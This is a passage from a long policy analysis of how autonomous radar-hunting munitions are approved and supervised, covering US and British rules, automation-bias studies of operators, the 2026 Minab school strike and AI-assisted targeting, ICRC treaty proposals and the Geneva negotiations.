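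The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026), would write much of the review into law. A future defence secretary could not then remove it by issuing a new directive. Approvals would expire after three years, so no weapon could stay approved indefinitely on the basis of early tests. The test office would have to ensure that each weapon was tested realistically, and the department would report to Congress every year until 2037.

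The bill is looser than the directive in other ways. It would leave verification to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman only before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to block a weapon. The bill exempts supervised weapons that defend any kind of target against sudden or massed attacks, whereas the directive limits this exemption to certain kinds of defence. The bill sorts weapons into two levels of risk to human life but requires the same review for both.

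The imagined munition would face a much stricter test under the bill than under the directive. The bill would require people to monitor it and be able to disengage it, which is impossible without a link, so it could enter service only through an exception for weapons that lack continuous human monitoring. The defence secretary would have to find it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision, then notify the defence committees. Any one committee could object within 30 days.

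That exception would require testers to measure how often the munition attacked the wrong radar on its own and compare that with how often a supervised weapon did so in the same conditions. The directive does not require this comparison. The supervised weapon's error rate depends on how many mistakes its operators catch.

A separate provision by Senator Mark Kelly in the annual defence bill aims to keep people in charge of decisions to use lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but panel approval alone does not make them law.

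### Fewer testers and a new command

Both the directive and the Coons-Reed bill depend heavily on DOT&E. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying that an internal review had found redundant work. The order did not change the office's legal duties, and it still publishes assessments, including the one on the AARGM-ER cited earlier. It is not yet clear whether the cut has weakened its scrutiny. But under the directive, the office decides how much retesting a modified weapon needs, and a smaller staff has less time to question a service's claim that a change is minor.

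The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in late 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully reflect the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers from the start and testing in repeated cycles. Early involvement would help with the imagined munition, because testers could ask for data on friendly radars before engineers settled the design.

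The Pentagon is reorganising to get autonomous weapons into service faster. In July 2026 Hegseth created a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

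Creating the command requires legislation. Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a military service, and officials plan to talk to Congress by the end of 2026 about the command's authority to buy equipment. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers.

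The 2023 directive would apply to the new command, because it covers every part of the department. It requires specific approval before combatant commanders use weapons that are not exempt. But its list of organisations that must submit new weapons for review includes only one combatant command, Special Operations Command. If the new command develops its own weapons, the revised directive should add it to that list. Otherwise it might be unclear who has to request the review.

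### British rules and Article 36

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need approval at a higher level. A separate policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

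The American review first considers whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. The British rules, JSP 936, start from whether a system uses AI and how risky it is. A radar-hunting munition with a neural network would come under both. An older design that used fixed rules to compare radar pulses with a library would still need American approval but might fall outside JSP 936, leaving the British to rely on their ordinary safety and legal checks. JSP 936 does not set a general limit on mistaken attacks either.

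Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that develop or buy a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain is a member. The United States is not, but its own rules require legal reviews.

A legal review is only a partial safeguard against targeting errors. Weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target are illegal, so lawyers need to know how often the munition would mistake a civilian radar for a military one. But the law of war mainly protects civilians and others who are not fighting, and does not generally protect an army from its own weapons. A munition that never attacked a civilian radar but often attacked friendly batteries could therefore pass the review. States also conduct their own reviews. No international body checks them, and states do not have to publish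 the results.

Much less is public about approval in China, Russia and Israel. China and Russia are parties to the protocol, so they must review new weapons, but neither has published a procedure as detailed as the American directive. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China supported restrictions on a very narrow class of weapons, which excludes any that a person can stop once they have started. That position does not show how China tests or approves its own weapons.

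Neither Israel nor India has joined the protocol, though Israel has told other governments that it reviews new weapons for legality. India appears to have bought the Harpy, the weapon in service that most resembles the imagined munition. Neither government has published the error rate it accepted or the tests it relied on.

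## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Requiring an operator's approval makes a weapon safer only if the operator rejects wrong targets. If the machine proposes a wrong target 2% of the time and the operator misses one such error in ten, 0.2% of proposals end in a wrong attack:

2% × 10% = 0.2%

If the operator misses six in ten wrong targets, the figure is 1.2%. There appears to be no public count of how many real operators miss, so the evidence comes from studies of crews, experiments with volunteers and inquiries after accidents.

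### The arithmetic of a human check

Multiplying the machine's error rate by the operator's miss rate gives the rate of uncaught errors only if the miss rate is measured on the mistakes the machine actually makes. That miss rate is usually higher than the operator's average, because the operator and the machine work from the same sensor data, and poor data can mislead both.

In an invented example, a machine proposes 10,000 targets, 9,000 from clear data and 1,000 from poor data. It gets 40 of the clear cases and 160 of the poor ones wrong, which is 2% overall. The operator misses 5% of errors when the data are clear and 55% when they are poor. Trainers who planted wrong targets at random among the proposals would measure a miss rate of 10% and predict 20 wrong attacks. But the operator would actually approve 2 of the 40 errors and 88 of the 160. That makes 90 wrong attacks, or 0.9% of all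 proposals, more than four times the prediction.

Operators also reject correct proposals. If an operator rejected 5% of 9,800 correct proposals, 490 real targets would escape. In SEAD, each could be a radar that keeps guiding missiles at friendly aircraft.

The formulas for search munitions can include both kinds of human error. The table below extends Kish and colleagues' example of one target and 25 expected false targets. It assumes that the munition keeps flying after a veto, that the link never fails and that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's.

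| Operator | Hits the target | Hits a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| Approves 10% of false targets, vetoes 5% of real ones | 66.5% | 4.1% | 29.4% |
| Approves 60% of false targets, vetoes 5% of real ones | 57.1% | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| Approves 60% of false targets, vetoes 45% of real ones | 33.1% | 25.8% | 41.1% |

A careful operator prevents most false attacks and also increases hits, because a munition that hasn't been used on a false target can still attack a real one. The operator in the last row prevents few false attacks and reduces hits by more than a third. None of these operators would help much with a friendly radar of the same model as the enemy's if they had only its signal to judge by.

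### Hawley's research on Patriot crews

The longest record of people supervising an automated weapon comes from Patriot. After the friendly-fire losses of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his team at the laboratory read the inquiry files, interviewed people around the base and watched crews train.

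Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, concludes that people are very poor at supervising automated systems. They cannot stay vigilant for long while nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, they are slow to notice it and then have to understand the situation before they can judge whether to intervene. In his view, an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

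The Army expected operators to make up for the software's known errors in classifying aircraft and missiles. Hawley reports that nobody ever tested whether they could.

A safeguard can fail if operators do not understand the system's mode. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing. According to Hawley, an officer who saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order allowed the system to fire, and it shot down the US Navy F/A-18.

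The Army later added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. In one test of new software, Hawley found simulated friendly fire "all-too-frequent", though the crews had been poorly prepared. A decade later he reported that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

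Hawley's work is an insider's case study. It has no comparison group and does not measure how often operators miss the machine's mistakes. Hindsight is less of a problem than usual because he had described many of the same dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, instead attributes such accidents to poor contact between users and software contractors. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time. Specialists had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better vigilance would probably not have helped a crew that did not know about the fault. The two explanations are compatible, since Hawley also blames decisions that designers made years before the war.

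### Experiments with AI advice

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, which Hawley's case study could not. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

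In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

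How often participants changed their answers does not directly measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because changing an answer can also correct it. Participants were also bad at the task, so they had good reason to take advice. They were right in only 53% of the practice rounds, which had no time limit, when guessing would have scored 50%.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice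 scores.

That is encouraging, but the 8.3% counts only people who switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one, so it is not the miss rate in the opening calculation. A cadet who independently made the same mistake as the AI and kept to it does not count as biased, although in combat that would still be a wrong attack.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and interprets this as distrust of algorithms. Those figures are probably misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, which is close to that total, so it seems to have included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected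 the advice.

The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when its testing was described as still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were trusting the description itself. Real operators also depend on what testers tell them about a system.

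The cadets were students who knew they were taking part in a survey. They faced no danger and did not have to keep watch for long hours. About half of the advice they received was wrong, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a fielded system. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the machine can therefore weaken the human check. If a better machine cut wrong proposals from 2% to 0.5%, but its operator missed 60% of them instead of 10%, wrong attacks would rise from 0.2% to 0.3% of all proposals.

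Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who are more like the people who operate these weapons.

### Two services, two habits

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify a threat and fire without an operator's approval, but the two services have used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help to identify each object even when the system is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification friend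 or foe (IFF) system might be faulty.

The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. In 2024 the captain of USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, mistook US jets for missiles.

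A few accidents cannot show which service's habit is safer, but they show that crews can make mistakes by distrusting a system as well as by trusting it.

### Has the operator become a formality?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied the operator's role in air defence using cases that include Flight 655, the Patriot losses and the shooting down of two other airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In later work on loitering munitions, they argue that decades of automation have already weakened people's control over individual attacks, and that this control may now be "more nominal than meaningful". They think this has quietly lowered the standard of control that governments accept.

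According to Hawley, US air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

The Vincennes and the cadets are both evidence against a general claim that operators are a formality. The Vincennes crew's judgement decided the outcome, disastrously, and the cadets usually kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. Research that begins with accidents leaves out the times an operator saved an aircraft, which rarely become public. Bode and Watts acknowledge that public sources contain little information about how well operators control these weapons in practice. The evidence shows that approval can become a formality when training is poor and time is short, but it does not show how often this happens.

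### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The strike used Tomahawk cruise missiles, not autonomous weapons that choose targets in flight. It is relevant here because the US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-supported targeting system, to help people choose targets very quickly.

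Press accounts broadly agree that the information about the site was out of date. KEYT reports that sources told CNN the military believed the site was an Iranian naval base. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and some computer systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that officials ignored alerts in the target-development software to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency".

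AI's role in the deadly strike on an Iranian school is disputed. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several contributing causes, including old imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the review, but its headline goes further than the findings.

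Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Maven included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played.

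Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but the military then examined the case further. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Public evidence about the case still comes largely from unnamed officials.

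The accounts may conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. People could have left a wrong entry in a database, and the software could have turned it into a recommendation that others approved without checking. The machine and the approver would then have relied on the same wrong entry, like the operator and machine working from poor sensor data. But nobody has published enough evidence to establish that this happened.

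Checking targets carefully at this pace would have required many people. The Decoder cites reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Checking them all that day would take 21 people working one eight-hour shift each at ten minutes per target, or 500 people at four hours per target. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. At that scale, the 0.2% rate in the opening example would mean 27 wrong targets, and a 1.2% rate would mean 162. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened.

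Unlike a radar that can move and transmits for only a few seconds, the school was a fixed site that planners could have checked again before the war began.

### What helps

Independent information does the most to keep operators from repeating the machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs get people to question a system's output and verify it for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a radar-hunting weapon, a current list of friendly positions would probably help the operator more than a second display of the same radar pulses.

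Operators also need to practise with a system that fails. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases that teach crews when to trust the software and when to look harder. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from military education but do not prove one, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. Designers have to test the assumption that operators will respond correctly. CSET describes how Boeing made assumptions about how pilots would react to faulty new software on the 737 Max. Pilots responded differently on three flights, two of which ended in crashes that killed 346 people in total.

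A display can show that a match is weak or that a position is hours old, but there is less evidence that this helps operators catch mistakes. The cadets responded to a simple statement about testing, but if CNN's sources are right, officials in the Minab case ignored explicit warnings. Too many warnings can also hide the important one, as CSET argues happened before the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A rule that blocks approval until someone has checked an old entry would be harder to ignore than a warning, but more targets would be missed.

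More time helps only if the operator can use it to learn something new. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, argues that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The claim is too strong for training and procedures, which armed forces can change, but fair for the sensors and the radio link.

### When the radar is on the air for seconds

A brief radar transmission leaves the operator little time to catch a mistake during the attack. If a radar transmits for 15 seconds and the munition needs five to collect and match its pulses, at most ten remain for the alert to arrive, the operator to decide and the reply to get back. The volunteers had about that long just to look at a picture. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, though the British inquiry put it at about a minute.

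Staff have to do most of the useful checking before launch. They can compare the target list with the radars of allies and civilian operators, update the map of friendly batteries and rehearse likely failures. During the flight, avoidance zones can block attacks on known friendly positions without operator input. The operator can then look for things missing from the map, such as a battery that has just reported a move.

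Operators have more time to decide with some weapons than with others. The Mini Harpy's camera lets an operator keep watching a radar that is not transmitting, perhaps for minutes. The radar may move away in that time, but waiting is less dangerous while it is silent. Waiting is much harder to justify when the radar is already guiding a missile at a friendly aircraft. An operator with only a few seconds and the munition's own data can add little to the automated assessment.

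## Should a person have to approve each attack?

Governments, campaigners and lawyers give three main answers. Some want a person to approve every attack. Others would let a weapon choose its own targets, but only within limits on what it may attack, where, for how long and with what supervision. The United States holds that a commander's judgement in deciding to use the weapon can be enough.

The munition imagined earlier is a useful test of all three. It attacks any radar of three specified types within a set area for two hours, and nobody can contact it after launch.

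### Who holds each position

A ban on autonomous weapons would in practice require a person to select every target, because such weapons select their own. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is less clear how many of them would prohibit radar-hunting munitions, since, as Tan complains, people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

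The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps people caught up in armed conflict, doesn't ask for approval of every attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. All others would have to meet these conditions:

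- they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars
- users limit how long they operate, over what area and how many attacks they make
- users keep them away from places where civilians or civilian objects are present
- as far as is feasible, a person can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off
- where that is not feasible, they can destroy or disable themselves

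Campaigners and many states use "meaningful human control" as their general standard. The phrase attracts wide support partly because it suits both people who want a person to approve each attack and people who think limits on area and time are enough. In 2022 a group of 70 states used similarly broad wording at the United Nations, calling for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" by people.

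The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and the functions of a single weapon. Russia argues that existing law governs these weapons.

The American and ICRC positions overlap, since the US directive also calls for a weapon to finish its attacks within the intended area and time. But the United States lets commanders and officials set the limits, while the ICRC wants a treaty to fix some of them for everyone, including the rule against using these weapons near civilians.

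The table applies each position to four cases.

| Weapon and use | A person approves every attack | ICRC's proposed limits | Commander's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a radar the crew has selected | Allowed | Not covered, because a person chose the target | Allowed |
| Mini Harpy whose operator approves each strike | Allowed | Not covered, for the same reason | Allowed |
| Imagined munition over an empty desert | Banned | Allowed only if supervision is not feasible and it can disable itself | Allowed if the commander and reviewers find it appropriate |
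| The same munition near a busy port | Banned | Banned | Not ruled out |

The desert case depends on what "feasible" means. The Mini Harpy shows that makers can fit a data link to a munition of this kind. A government that bought one without a link would have to explain why supervision was not feasible. An enemy's ability to jam every usable frequency, for instance, would be a stronger reason than saving money.

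The ban on unpredictable weapons could also affect the munition. The ICRC expects unpredictable weapons to include those that use machine learning, and worries most about software that keeps learning after launch. A neural network that stops learning before launch avoids that problem, but its users may still be unable to explain why it mistook a weather radar for a military one. Read strictly, the treaty could ban a munition with a neural network and allow an older design with fixed rules, even if the older design made more mistakes.

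### What the law of war requires at launch

Existing law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it does not expressly require a person to approve each strike. This raises the question of when an autonomous weapon's attack begins. In the ICRC's view, it begins when a person activates the weapon, and each object the weapon then strikes counts as a separate attack. The commander would therefore have to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for the full two hours, and allow for any reasonably foreseeable change. States disagree about what counts as an attack, so not all accept this reading.

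Three rules govern that judgement. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An air-defence radar normally qualifies. An airport radar is normally a civilian object, but it could become a military objective if the enemy used its data to direct missiles. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking normally civilian objects like this, because their status can change between launch and strike.

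The commander also has to know whether other objects could trigger the weapon. The ICRC considers activating an autonomous weapon without this knowledge to be an indiscriminate attack, and therefore illegal. For the imagined munition, planners would need to survey the civilian emitters in the area and compare them with the target list. Planners often lack this information, which is much the same as N, the expected number of false targets in the earlier formulas. Poor intelligence could therefore make a launch unlawful and its risk impossible to calculate.

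The law sets no acceptable error rate. The ICRC asks users in one passage to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, and in another to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Only the second standard is achievable, because every weapon has some chance of mistaking something else for a target.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. That advantage is relatively easy to assess when a force is suppressing air defences. The ICRC concludes that a force sending loitering weapons against radars, as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, may consider how destroying each radar contributes to the whole attack. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but open a gap for aircraft.

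Civilian harm is harder to assess because it depends on where the radar is. Suppose a mobile radar could be in any of 20 places, all equally likely, and a strike in one of them would kill ten people in a neighbouring block of flats, while a strike in any of the others would kill no one. The expected toll is then half a death, which might seem acceptable for an important radar. On the ICRC's reading, however, the commander has to consider the strike beside the flats separately and, if ten deaths would be excessive, exclude that place with an avoidance zone.

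The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The ICRC argues that these duties still apply when an attacker chooses a weapon that nobody can call back. If a supervised weapon was available and would have spared civilians, the commander may have been obliged to use it.

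Whether it is feasible to get an operator's approval can depend on military circumstances, such as jamming or an urgent danger to aircraft. The law might therefore require approval for one attack on a radar but not for another on the same day.

The limits on area and time that follow from these rules would also reduce attacks on friendly radars.

### An object with people around it

Supporters of autonomy in the suppression of enemy air defences stress that the munition targets an object rather than a person. The ICRC accepts a version of this argument, since its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover such a munition.

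An attack on a radar can kill its crew, but soldiers operating a military radar are lawful targets, and a missile that a pilot had approved would kill them too. The difficult case is a crew whose members are wounded or have surrendered, because the law then protects them and the munition cannot recognise the change. Switching the radar off might save them from a weapon that follows only its signal, but a weapon that stores the radar's position or has a second sensor could still attack. An operator might notice a surrender on a video feed, but not on a display of radar pulses.

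Civilians near the radar have even less protection, because they cannot switch it off and may not know that it is a target. Avoidance zones can cover towns but not a passing bus, which an operator with a camera might see in time. Keeping the weapon over empty country reduces this risk, but gives the enemy a reason to put its radars in towns.

### Jamming and delay

Enemy jamming is one of the strongest arguments against requiring approval, but how strong it is depends on how often the operator's answer fails to arrive. The table extends the earlier example of one real target and 25 expected false targets. It uses the same careful operator, who approves 10% of the false targets the weapon proposes and vetoes 5% of the real ones. Each answer has the same independent chance of arriving in time, and the munition flies on after a veto.

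| Rule | Hits the target | Hits a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| Approval needed, all answers arrive in time | 66.5% | 4.1% | 29.4% |
| Approval needed, 80% arrive in time | 53.6% | 3.6% | 42.8% |
| Approval needed, 50% arrive in time | 33.8% | 2.6% | 63.6% |
| 50% arrive in time, and the weapon attacks if it gets no answer | 59.5% | 19.7% | 20.8% |

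In this example, if a careful operator approves only 10% of false targets, requiring approval does not reduce the number of hits unless more than about 20% of the operator's answers are lost or late. If the operator approved 60% of false targets, that limit would fall to about 8%. If only half the answers arrive in time, the careful operator still prevents most false attacks, but far fewer weapons reach their target.

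The last row describes a compromise in which the weapon follows the operator's answer if it receives one and otherwise decides automatically whether to attack. This produces more hits and fewer false attacks than a weapon without an operator, but almost one flight in five still ends in a false attack.

Requiring approval could do more harm than the table shows. An enemy is likely to concentrate its jamming around its air defences, so answers would most often fail to arrive when the weapon had found a real radar. The table also counts every missed radar equally, although aircrew could die because of a few seconds' delay if the radar is already guiding a missile at them.

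Commanders could address that danger without letting the munition attack on its own for its whole two-hour flight. If friendly aircraft need ten minutes to cross the defended area, the munition could attack without approval only during the crossing. Those minutes matter most to the aircrew because enemy radars are especially likely to transmit then. But if the raid is delayed, the aircraft could arrive after the munition has gone back to requiring approval.

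### Would the machine make fewer mistakes?

The United States argues that autonomy can protect civilians. In another 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government stated that automated functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". This is plausible for some tasks. A receiver measures thousands of radar pulses more precisely than any person could, and software does not panic or get tired.

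The machine proposes the target with or without an approval step, so requiring approval only adds a person who can refuse. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, that person cannot start an attack that the machine did not propose. A bad operator mainly causes harm by refusing real targets, which leaves enemy radars working and the munition in the air to find something else. Even the worst operator in the earlier table, who vetoed 45% of real targets, slightly reduced the share of flights that hit a false target.

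The claim that machines make fewer mistakes therefore supports using good recognition software more than it supports removing human approval. It would count against approval if operators refused so many real targets that the surviving radars harmed friendly forces more than the prevented mistakes helped them. No public data on radar-hunting weapons settle whether this happens.

### Who is responsible for the wrong target?

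The commander who launches the munition does not know which radar it will hit. Critics regard this as a basic loss of control. Older weapons present the same problem, and states have dealt with it by setting limits on them. A 1907 convention requires certain naval contact mines to become harmless when their users lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small bombs, but exempts some that carry fewer than ten. Each bomb in an exempt weapon must detect and engage a single object, and must be able to destroy and deactivate itself.

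The states that joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions accepted some weapons that find their targets after launch. This precedent supports limiting such weapons more than it supports allowing the imagined munition. The exempt munitions search a small area for a short time, so a commander can predict what they might find much better than with the imagined munition.

Uncertainty about the target can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the munition attacks a civilian radar, the cause may be an entry in the emitter library, a poor test, an old map or the commander's choice of area. The ICRC insists that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful and cannot pass that duty to a machine. But criminal guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended. A commander who followed every procedure might have committed no crime, although the state could still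 owe compensation.

An operator's approval identifies someone to hold responsible, but not necessarily the right person. A Patriot crew decided to fire on the RAF Tornado in 2003, but British officials concluded that the incident had no single cause. An operator with ten seconds to decide and a misleading display could be blamed for errors that others made months earlier. It would help more to record who chose the target types, threshold, area and avoidance zones, and what they knew at the time. Investigators would need these records whether or not an operator approved the strike.

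### One mistake in many weapons

Munitions with the same software tend to make the same mistake, unlike people, whose mistakes vary. In the earlier example of an area where a common local radar resembles the target, about half of all flights end in a wrong attack. If the commander launches many munitions at once, most of the wrong attacks could happen before anyone notices the first.

Operator approval could interrupt the sequence, but only if the operator recognises the mistake. Operators who rely on the same faulty database may all approve the same kind of error. Limiting the number of weapons in the air at once is more dependable. If the commander launches four and checks the results before sending more, the first group will make about two wrong attacks on average, and there is a 94% chance of at least one that could reveal the problem. This takes longer and requires a way to find out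 what the weapons hit.

Shared software also has an advantage, because once engineers have found the fault, they can correct it in every unused munition. Retraining hundreds of operators would take much longer.

### The decision in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

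The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for such an instrument, but JURIST describes the campaign's count as also including states that are only open to negotiating one.

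Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are reasonable, because experts now have a task and a deadline, which is more than years of discussion had produced, but the states that opposed a treaty can still stop one.

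The decision also misses the 2026 deadline that the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president jointly called for in 2023, when they urged states to finish negotiating binding rules. They were still calling for such rules this August (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. Other treaties were negotiated this way, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind states that make or use radar-hunting munitions if they did not join. It might still influence them, for instance if their allies could no longer buy or host weapons without an operator.

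Much of the campaign for a treaty concerns a ban on weapons that target people. Radar-hunting munitions would more likely come under the rules for other autonomous weapons, so the details of those rules matter more to SEAD than the ban does. A clause on "human control" that did not mention area, time or civilian emitters would change little, but a strict ban on use near civilian objects would rule out many of the places where air defences are located.

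### American and Chinese statements

The United States does not support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said that competitors might compel the country to develop them. In 2023 the United States issued a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late November 2024.

China's 2018 paper would restrict only weapons that are lethal, free of human intervention, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. The imagined munition would probably fall outside this class. Nobody could stop it, but it does not learn in flight, and its users would deny that it was indiscriminate.

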